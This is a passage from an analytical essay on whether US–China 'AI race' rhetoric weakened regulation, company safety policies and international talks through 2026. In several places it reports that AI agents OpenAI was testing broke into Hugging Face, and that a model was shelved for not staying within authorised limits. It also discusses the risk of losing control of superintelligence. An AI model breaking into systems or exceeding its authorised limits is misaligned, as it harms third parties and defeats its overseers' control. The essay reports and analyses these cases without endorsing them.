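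Friendly competition could still weaken safety if it put more developers at the frontier, as Clifford hoped to do. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, halving the enmity between two teams that don't know their own or each other's skill can remove the risk of disaster, but with five such teams at the same level of enmity, the risk is still 60%. So far, though, the allies have put most of their money into data centres and the use of AI, and few of their companies are close to the American leaders.

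### Staying out of the race

By 2026, critics in several of these countries were arguing that race language harmed their own countries, whatever its effect on the United States and China. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, calls the arms-race metaphor "actively harmful" to "middle powers", meaning the richer and middle-income countries other than the United States and China. It argues that the metaphor makes AI policy look like a choice between two sides, when most of these countries would do better to find out which foreign chips, data and software they depend on and where they have something to sell. The article suggests that people have mistaken competition between companies for competition between nations. A few American and Chinese companies are competing for market share, so one company's gain is often another's loss.

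In *The Great AI Game*, written in cooperation with the Austrian defence ministry, Späth (2026) accepts that the United States and China are in a winner-take-all race but denies that other countries are. He argues that no other country can control every layer of the technology, so in practice the others must choose between kinds of "managed dependency". He thinks most states mistakenly compete at the frontier, where they can't win. They can get AI that is good enough for their purposes because open models have regularly caught up with the best ones within months. This could change if the leading companies learn to prevent others from copying their models.

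The countries the Bennett School cites as having their own plans are not US treaty allies. Vietnam relies on its largest technology company, FPT, and on local research into Vietnamese language models, while also working with foreign partners. India has built public digital infrastructure and sells it abroad. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that countries could bargain with both Washington and Beijing as long as the two compete mainly for customers. If the two came to see AI mainly as a weapon and restricted their best systems to trusted partners, other countries would have to choose a side and show that they could protect the technology from the other side's spies.

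## Effects on regulation, safety work and international talks

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States have used the China argument in most of the big legislative fights since 2024, with mixed results. Judging how much it mattered in any one fight requires looking at the reasons the deciding politicians gave and at what happened when opponents used the same argument against other bills.

### State laws

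California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive AI models test them for catastrophic dangers before release and keep the ability to shut them down. According to Transformer, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

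Newsom didn't mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models when a small specialised one could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system made important decisions or handled sensitive data. He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. OpenAI had warned that the bill could drive engineers out of the state, so if Newsom was worried about competition, it may have been from other states, such as Texas.

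Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The bill was milder, and Anthropic supported it. The Chinese threat looked bigger in 2025, after DeepSeek's R1, than in 2024, so the contents of the two bills probably explain the different outcomes better than concern about China does.

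In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most AI laws. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1, with its main promoter, Ted Cruz, eventually joining the majority. Hardly any of the moratorium's Republican opponents doubted that America had to beat China, but they had other concerns. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices and feared that the moratorium would leave children unprotected. Many Republican governors objected to losing their powers.

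Supporters failed again late that year to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill. Trump then issued his December order, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money. A president can't repeal state laws, so in March 2026 the White House also asked Congress to override many state AI laws.

Days after the December order, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027. She had insisted on changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. In August 2025, Illinois had banned AI systems from acting as therapists, but this is a weaker counter-example because few people would argue that the US needs AI therapists to stay ahead of China.

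The argument may also have had effects that are harder to observe. According to Transformer, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Some legislators may have dropped bills before a vote because they feared the fund would spend that money against them.

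### The order that Trump postponed

On 21 May 2026, Trump cited the US lead over China when he postponed signing an order on AI and cybersecurity. His officials had drafted it after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Under the order, companies could voluntarily give security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days early. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

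David Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, had phoned the president that morning. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system, slow American developers and give China the lead. The drafters had expected this objection and had stated in the order that it created no licensing requirement. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) adds that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls, while Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the review. Sacks himself had reportedly said earlier that week that he wouldn't oppose it.

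One source offered a simpler explanation for what Frazier and Rozenshtein describe, that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, Trump cited China because it was the reason that sounded best in front of reporters. He was also under pressure to require testing. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists had just asked him to do so, and 79% of Republican voters supported it in a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

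Twelve days later he signed an order after all. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences. The Commerce secretary gained a role, and the government's early access shrank from 90 days to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

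The last-minute lobbying caused a twelve-day delay and apparently cut the time officials would have had to examine a model by two-thirds. Losing two months matters for a country trying to find the holes in its hospital and banking software before hackers do. But the review was voluntary in both versions, and it built on an existing arrangement. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that the Commerce Department had signed agreements with leading developers earlier in 2026 to test their models before release. Trump presents the whole effort as serving security and "global AI dominance" in the published text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Chatham House had warned in 2023 that race framing could turn ethical principles into a means of getting ahead.

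### Europe's delay

The EU kept its AI Act but in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as screening job applicants were moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside products like medical devices to August 2028. The European Commission wanted the delay partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. It also wanted to cut costs for European companies, which fits Emmanuel Macron's remark about resynchronising with the rest of the world.

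The EU kept the separate duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which are the models a race to AGI would be about. If it had decided to drop safety in order to win that race, it would presumably have cut those duties first. In the same law, the EU also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

### Abiri's "Regulation Sacrifice"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the reasoning that Cruz and Sacks relied on. Under this reasoning, a government puts off safety rules until it has an unassailable lead, expecting to write better ones later from a position of strength. Earlier critics had argued about whether there was a race, but Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is one and asks whether dropping the rules would make a country any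 safer.

He says the bargain makes sense only if the lead lasts, if the rules would have slowed developers enough to matter, and if being first adds more security than hurried, lightly supervised AI takes away.

Abiri offers the most evidence that a lead in AI would not last. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. It shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and, in 2024, nearly twelve times as much private investment. Abiri argues that knowledge escapes through open models, published research and people who change jobs, so a country that scraps its safeguards takes on permanent risks for an advantage that lasts months.

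Some of these figures make the convergence look greater than it was. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024, but the best models were by then close to the highest score they could be expected to reach, so a leader had little room to pull away. The fact that leads last only months also won't reassure people who believe in a decisive strategic advantage, because on that theory a few months might be enough. Abiri replies that if AI becomes that powerful, developers in a hurry are likely to lose control of it, leaving no winner.

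He is less convincing about whether rules slow developers down. He argues that well-designed rules often help innovation, but acknowledges that much of the research comes from environmental law. A factory that has to reduce its waste may discover a cheaper process, but it is harder to see what a laboratory gains by waiting 90 days. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May order, admitted that the wait was a real drawback.

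On security, Abiri expects cyberattacks and disinformation first, then help with biological weapons, then AGI that people can't control. A country that removed its safeguards would be exposed to all of these, whatever its rival did. Paul Scharre had made the same point about armies that endanger themselves by rushing.

Abiri sees a milder version of the bargain in China. When China issued its rules for generative AI in July 2023, it dropped the draft's licensing requirement and a demand for accuracy that no language model could have met. It kept the security assessments and political censorship. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Abiri concedes that the evidence about motives is circumstantial, because Chinese officials debate such things in private. The officials may have wanted economic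 growth and given little thought to America.

### Safety rules inside companies

Race framing could weaken safety without any change in the law if developers dropped their own precautions because of a foreign rival. The closest example is Google, which in February 2025 abandoned a 2018 promise not to use AI for weapons. Two of its executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, described a global competition in a post and wrote that "democracies should lead". Google also had a commercial reason, since it wanted defence contracts. The change affected what Google would sell and to whom, and did not reduce the testing of its models.

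Anthropic's change in February 2026 had more to do with testing and control. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate for the next model. Under the rewritten policy, according to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced on. Anthropic argued in the policy that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace.

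That argument applies to a competitor in any country. In February 2026 Anthropic's closest competitors were OpenAI and Google, both American. OpenAI had adopted a similar clause in April 2025 that allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Neither Anthropic's clause nor OpenAI's is limited to Chinese developers. Anthropic's clause also works much like the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, which does not include countries. In that model, the leading team can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

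China may still matter indirectly. If American companies cut corners because of competition with one another, Congress could stop them by imposing the same rules on all of them. But it can't make rules for Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, and in 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senators that an American pause would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". Fear of China then becomes a reason to reject a law that would let American companies slow down together.

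Developers also held back in 2026, somewhat to their own disadvantage. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected companies. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and in August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. In September, according to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI shelved the planned release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Chinese developers were still trying to catch up throughout. But OpenAI paused only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so these decisions do not prove that testing had been thorough enough.

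### Talks, 2023 to early 2026

In November 2023, a year after the American chip controls, the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. With 26 other countries and the EU, they acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Abiri complains that the only firm commitment was to meet again. China's representative, Wu Zhaohui, insisted in his speech that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI.

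In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution at the United Nations on safe AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use the technology. Neither was binding. In between, on 14 May, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first official talks on AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden.

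That November, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first limit on AI that the two presidents had stated jointly, but it was a single sentence and included no way to verify compliance.

The Paris summit of February 2025 is often cited as an example of the AI race harming international talks, because the United States refused to sign the final statement. Britain also refused but gave a different reason, saying the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. China and about 60 other countries signed. Trump had announced the previous month that the United States would leave the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, so his officials would probably have disliked a multilateral statement on AI even if China had no AI industry.

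A meeting on military AI held a year later in A Coruña, Spain, fits the critics' warning better. Only 35 of the 85 countries there endorsed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want those limits to make them fall behind their adversaries.

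Race language has also made it riskier for American politicians to talk to Chinese experts. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill in spring 2026 and called for cooperation on AI regulation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, according to Transformer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent in charge.

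### Calls to slow down, and a dialogue with China

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Three years after warning senators against a pause, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on how fast to develop AI, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Zuckerberg did not think the whole industry had to slow down.

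Trump first responded two days later, saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later in the month he rejected the proposed slowdown, saying that the United States was not going to put on the brakes. On 29 September, however, he and six technology companies signed an unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors, a voluntary version of the proposed oversight.

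By then Trump, who said he was beating China, had also made an agreement with it. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington on 25 September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, prints both governments' statements, in which the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the State Council calls them an "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had accepted Trump's new name for the technology. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing said only that it respected the American wording.

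In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, several specialists explained what the channel would need. Paul Triolo expected it to cover cases like an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. But each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then both would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to qualify. California law already requires such reports, though to state officials, and it is one of the state laws that the White House has been trying to override. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results in Washington might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

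Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer account from the Chinese news agency, which said that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control.

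Neither leader had softened his position much elsewhere. Washington had tightened its chip restrictions a few days before the meeting, and Beijing was threatening countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. On the day they met, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)).

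The claim that race framing crowds out cooperation is too strong. The two governments have talked about AI under both Biden and Trump, and they reached their furthest-reaching arrangement so far when American race rhetoric was most intense. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had shown what an accident could look like, which may have been more persuasive than any change of tone. A weaker version of the claim still holds, because everything the two countries have agreed to is voluntary and neither has accepted a limit on how powerful its AI may become. At the September summit, Trump gave America's lead as his reason for not wanting new guardrails.

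### The risk of war

Nobody has identified a case in which talk of an AI race brought the United States and China closer to fighting, but there are arguments about how it might. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall and his co-authors, argues that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, perhaps to the point where a weaker nuclear power lets a machine decide when to launch. There is a precedent in the Soviet Union's partly automatic launch system, known as the "dead hand".

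Rendall and his co-authors also point out that AI's contribution to military strength is hard to measure. Satellites can photograph missile sites, as American ones did in 1961, but two governments can look at the same AI system and disagree about how much it strengthens their rival, and each might enter a war expecting to win. Some analysts fear that AI could find hidden nuclear submarines and so make a surprise attack look possible. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would prevent this. Rendall and his co-authors answer that the fear alone could make a government quick to attack. They accept that AI might instead reduce the risk of war, for example by helping to monitor arms control agreements.

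There is better evidence of economic retaliation. On 2 December 2024 the United States extended its chip controls, and the next day China banned exports to America of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. China later suspended the ban, and as of the Shenzhen meeting the suspension was due to expire by the end of November 2026. Each side did react to the other, but China was responding to a trade restriction, and both governments have so far stopped short of anything worse.

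The Lima statement and Bessent's account of Shenzhen are weak evidence against the warning, because they show the United States and China promising more caution with military AI while talk of a race increased. The promises were easy to make, since neither government had announced a plan to let a machine make the decisions in question, and neither can check what the other is doing.

Of the ways race framing could lead to a crisis, an accident is probably the easiest to imagine. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the new channel might deal with incidents such as an AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital by mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, American officials would have had to persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered it, a year after their government announced that it was in a race for global dominance.

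## Did the rhetoric cause the race or describe it?

By 2026 American AI companies were clearly racing one another. It is much less clear whether the United States and China were racing, at least toward AGI, and some of the scholars who had worried longest about race rhetoric were among the most doubtful.

The competition has three plausible explanations besides rhetoric: companies want customers, AI has become too useful for governments to ignore, and the United States and China were rivals before AI mattered much to either. These explanations differ on when competition would speed up and who would take part.

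| Explanation | When competition should speed up | Who should compete |
|---|---|---|
| Race rhetoric | After boasts, threats and slogans, even if the technology has hardly changed | The countries that the speakers name |
| Commerce | After a product shows that there is a market | Companies that could take each other's customers, in the same country or not |
| Capability | After technical advances | Every government with enough money and engineers |
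| Older hostility | After disputes over trade, Taiwan or security | The United States and China, in many technologies besides AI |

All four could be partly right.

### Ó hÉigeartaigh's "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning, returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which became a chapter in a book the following year. His argument has roughly five steps:

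1. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win.
2. China is not trying to win the race that Americans describe, in which one country reaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and turns it into lasting dominance.
3. People linked to the United States constructed and promoted that story almost entirely on their own, and AI companies use it to defend policies that benefit them.
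4. When people describe AI as too powerful for a rival to have, developers feel pressure to be first and may cut corners on safety.
5. If the story spreads far enough, it may fulfil itself.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quote the source passages for the first four steps, and Transformer reports the last one.

The definition in the first step matters less than it seems to, because a government that believes it is in a race can waste money, keep secrets and skip tests even if no other country is racing. Soviet biologists, for example, spent two decades racing against an American weapons programme that had already ended.

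Most of the specialists' evidence on China supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. He and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers see current AI methods as a promising step towards AGI, but probably not enough to reach it. They also think it is unclear whether China's top leaders even want AGI as Americans define it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also explains how the story could affect people who don't believe in superintelligence. An official who considers AI an ordinary but important technology will still want to stay ahead of China, and so will support some of the same measures as a colleague who expects the winner to dominate the world. He thinks this mixture of beliefs is itself destabilising, and asks whether mutually assured destruction would have worked if leaders had held very different ideas of what nuclear weapons could do.

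The last step is a forecast. If China isn't racing to superintelligence, American rhetoric hasn't yet made it do so, and the self-fulfilling prophecy, in Merton's sense, remains unfulfilled. Ó hÉigeartaigh can't consistently say that the same race is a fiction and that rhetoric has already created it.

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung took much the same position in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* in October 2026. They say China isn't visibly racing but may feel it has to if the narrative takes hold. They compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest exaggerated a foreign threat. The US Air Force's missile forecasts would fit that description.

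Rendall and his co-authors doubt that even the United States has consistently raced, because it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. This is good evidence against a race to AGI, but it doesn't show that Washington had stopped competing, because David Sacks thought selling chips to China was a way of winning. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already denied that a race to AGI was under way, so the newer paper isn't a fully independent opinion.

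### Companies against companies

In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe a real race to AGI, but one between American companies, with "the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". In their account, commercial competition drives the race and the rhetoric protects it from regulators. This fits the record better than the 2018 warning that rhetoric could spark a race.

American developers were competing with each other before Putin's school lesson. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email later released in their court case, that if people were going to build powerful AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. American politicians later applied the same reasoning to China that Altman had applied to another Californian company.

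The pace quickened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google and Microsoft announced their own chatbots a day apart the following February. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told The Verge he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", meaning Google. The companies were watching each other, but ChatGPT's success had also shown them that there was a market, which fits the commercial explanation.

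Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment that year, up 77% from about $410 billion in 2025. Not all of it is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but data centres account for much of the growth. The Pentagon's AI budget request for 2024 was $1.8 billion, about 0.25% of the companies' 2026 plans. Investors wouldn't fund this much spending merely because politicians wanted to beat China.

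Race rhetoric may still make the spending easier. Companies have invoked China when asking for power stations, exemptions from state laws and the right to train models on copyrighted work. OpenAI warned that without that right, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". If such appeals succeed, a data centre may open sooner or a model may reach customers with less testing, even though the company would have built both anyway.

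Chinese companies have also affected the pace directly. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Altman called it invigorating to have a new competitor and said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This complicates The Wire China's account of an all-American race. But Altman was responding to a good, cheap product, and he might have done the same if a French company had released it.

Commercial interests can't explain the US chip export controls of October 2022, which cost American companies a great deal of business. Nvidia opposed the controls and spent the next three years trying to get back into the Chinese market.

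### The technology and the older quarrel

Ian Hogarth predicted in 2018 that governments would compete because of what AI could do. The timing of several decisions fits his forecast. Chinese officers took an interest in AI after AlphaGo's victory in 2016, and the Politburo called for attention to AGI five months after ChatGPT appeared. France, Britain, South Korea and Japan also increased their spending, although nobody was threatening them with AI.

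Russia also fits Hogarth's explanation better than the rhetorical one. Putin made the most famous remark, and Musk and Mark Esper both named Russia as a competitor. If rhetoric were enough to cause a race, Russia should be one of the main racers. It has some capable AI companies, but it lacks the chips and capital to keep up with the leaders, and sanctions since 2022 have made both harder to get.

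But AI's growing power doesn't explain why the United States welcomed a strong AI industry in South Korea and tried to hold one back in China. The reason lies in its wider quarrel with China. In 2015, two years before Putin's remark, the American government refused to let Intel sell its Xeon processors to Chinese supercomputing centres, saying that China was using supercomputers for nuclear weapons research. The trade war began in 2018. The following year the United States restricted sales to the telecoms company Huawei and pressed the Netherlands not to let China have the most advanced chip-making machines.

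The two countries would probably have fought over chips even if AI research had stalled in 2017. The 2022 controls were far broader than the 2015 refusal, but they extended a practice that began before officials worried about AGI.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Graylin accepts that the competition and the risks are real. He objects to Washington's account of them, in which the first country to reach AGI wins a permanent advantage, so the only rational policy is to develop AI as fast as possible while denying China as much technology as possible. He warns that a strategy based on this incomplete account could turn out far worse than the threat it is supposed to meet.

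Rhetoric may have shaped what officials thought they were competing for. Commerce, capability and old hostility can together explain most of the spending and the choice of rival, but not that goal. When the goal changed in 2025 from reaching AGI first to selling American technology to the world, Washington could call chip sales to China a victory. Nvidia was also lobbying hard, so the new goal can't fully explain the sales.

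### A lead that buys time

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most developed defence of racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He accepted that hurried AI is dangerous, but argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" because the leader can use part of it for safety. If the United States is twelve months ahead, it can stop for six months to work on making its AI obey people reliably and still finish first. With a lead of only one month, it has to choose between safety and winning. In this view, slowing down early, as critics want, would waste time that America will need later.

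The model in *Racing to the Precipice* gives Aschenbrenner some support, since its leading team chooses more safety when its lead is bigger. He also wanted Washington to negotiate and oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Rendall and his co-authors reply that Aschenbrenner makes several assumptions. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its rules, or else disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. It would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign of this in an administration that has said it intends to pursue "global AI dominance". Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, but an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home.

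In practice, a company can't use America's lead over China to slow down if another American company is a few weeks behind it. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of a single national project, which would have largely solved this problem, but no such project exists. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 and reportedly shelved a model in September, so leading companies can sometimes wait. But OpenAI was responding to the misbehaviour of its own systems, and its two-week pause was much shorter than the months Aschenbrenner had in mind.

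The lead may also be too short to be of much use, if Dan Wang is right that Chinese laboratories would soon follow.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to Transformer, he credited the idea to a draft from RAND. A group of democracies would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' supply of important chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a coalition with much stronger, AI-equipped armed forces.

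Amodei's argument is stronger than simple nationalism. He was asking who should hold a very dangerous technology if somebody is going to build it, and many people who dislike American policy would still choose an alliance of elected governments over the Chinese Communist Party. He also promised to share the gains, which Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had recommended in 2018 to make racing less attractive.

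However, China's leaders would see his offer very differently. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted countries to feel safe coming second, whereas Amodei's conditions would require China's leaders to give up their system of government. They would have reason to fear the coalition whether they accepted or refused. Chinese and Russian officials could also read what he wrote. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that he used the phrases "robust military superiority" and "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

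### "The Manhattan Trap"

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman ask whether a race would make sense even if the assumptions behind it were true. They suppose that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* likewise treats the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage as a premise to examine separately. Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The leap in capability must be extremely fast, because other states could keep up with a gradual one or interfere in time. It must also defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate.

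If both conditions hold, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps using cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid this danger if China didn't realise what was at stake, but that contradicts the starting assumption. It could try to keep the project secret, but the project would probably be too big to hide. China might hold back if it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and America could lose. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear escalation in the Cuban missile crisis was "1 in 3 to even".

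If America got through the race without a war, it would have a system that could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces, so losing control of that system would be as dangerous as losing to China. Control is likely to be hardest when progress is very rapid. If control held, the few people in charge would have extraordinary power over their own country, after a hurried and secret project in which the public had no say. Katzke and Futerman think that a successful American project would probably undermine the democracy it was meant to protect.

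They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. If they are right, race rhetoric is most dangerous in the world its strongest believers describe, where AI can disarm a nuclear power and a mistaken belief that China is racing could start a war. If AI brings only gradual gains, the same mistake might waste money and weaken some rules.

Katzke and Futerman's solution is less convincing. They want the two countries to verify that neither is building superintelligence, and say this is feasible because such a project would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. But by 2026 the most capable systems came from companies that sold them to the public, and an inspector in one of their data centres would have trouble telling a dangerous training run from one for an ordinary product. They also write that in 2024 most of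 Washington wanted a general technological lead over China rather than a race to superintelligence, and they offer little argument against that more modest aim.

Some prominent advocates of beating China share part of their worry. Eric Schmidt, who chaired the NSCAI, and Alexandr Wang, who bought the "AI War" advertisement, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. They warned that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI, and that if several powers did so, it would amount to "global Russian roulette".

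### The cost of keeping quiet

Defenders of the race framing can also argue that ignoring a real rival is worse than worrying about an imaginary one. Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. A government that wrongly dismissed this warning might not get another chance. Stanley Baldwin mistakenly reassured Britain about the German air force in 1934, but the country had time to correct his error.

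The invented assurance game gives this argument some weight. A government that holds back while its rival races gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get by racing. A government that races while its rival holds back gets 3 instead of 4, so a false alarm seems less harmful than complacency. But the rival is unlikely to hold back for long. Once it notices and starts racing too, both sides get 2 instead of 4, so each loses as much from the false alarm as a government would lose from complacency.

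Few critics of the framing want people to stop discussing competition between the two countries. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call their rivalry in AI "inevitable for now". An intelligence agency can report how many chips China has, how good its models are and what its army is buying without claiming that Beijing is in a race for world domination. Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, takes Chinese technology very seriously but would rather speak of winning "the AI future", because he sees no clear end point and no medal for first place. The word "race" is popular partly because it attracts money and attention that a table of chip counts doesn't, so voters and ministers might ignore more careful reporting.

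### Whether anyone can test the warnings

A warning about a self-fulfilling prophecy is hard to refute, because the people who issued it can say they were right if a race breaks out and that governments listened if it doesn't. Rendall and his co-authors claim that China "may feel compelled" to race if the narrative takes hold. This is even harder to refute, because "may" allows for either outcome and they don't say when the narrative would take hold.

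A race doesn't confirm the warning unless rhetoric explains something that money, technology and old hostility don't. If there is no race, the warning deserves credit only if officials heard it and changed course. Officials in Washington plainly didn't, since the government named its strategy *Winning the Race*. So if China still isn't racing to AGI several years from now, the most natural conclusion will be that the rhetoric was less provocative than the critics feared. The critics could still argue that their warnings worked in Beijing, where Fu Ying and others were making similar ones in 2018, but they would have to show that such warnings affected a decision.

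A forecast specific enough to be proved wrong would be more useful. For example, someone could predict that if the White House keeps describing AI as a race for dominance, China will have a state AGI project with pooled computing power by the end of 2029. Inspecting or photographing the data centres could help test that forecast, though it might not settle every dispute about such a project.

Testing whether the rhetoric caused the race also requires agreement on what a race is. Grace imagines champions playing aggressive chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but it isn't a chess tournament. Similarly, many people can be building AI very fast without being in a game that rewards speed. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the contest with China isn't a race and isn't worth running. For a test of the rhetoric, how the players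 behave matters more than whether the game rewards speed.

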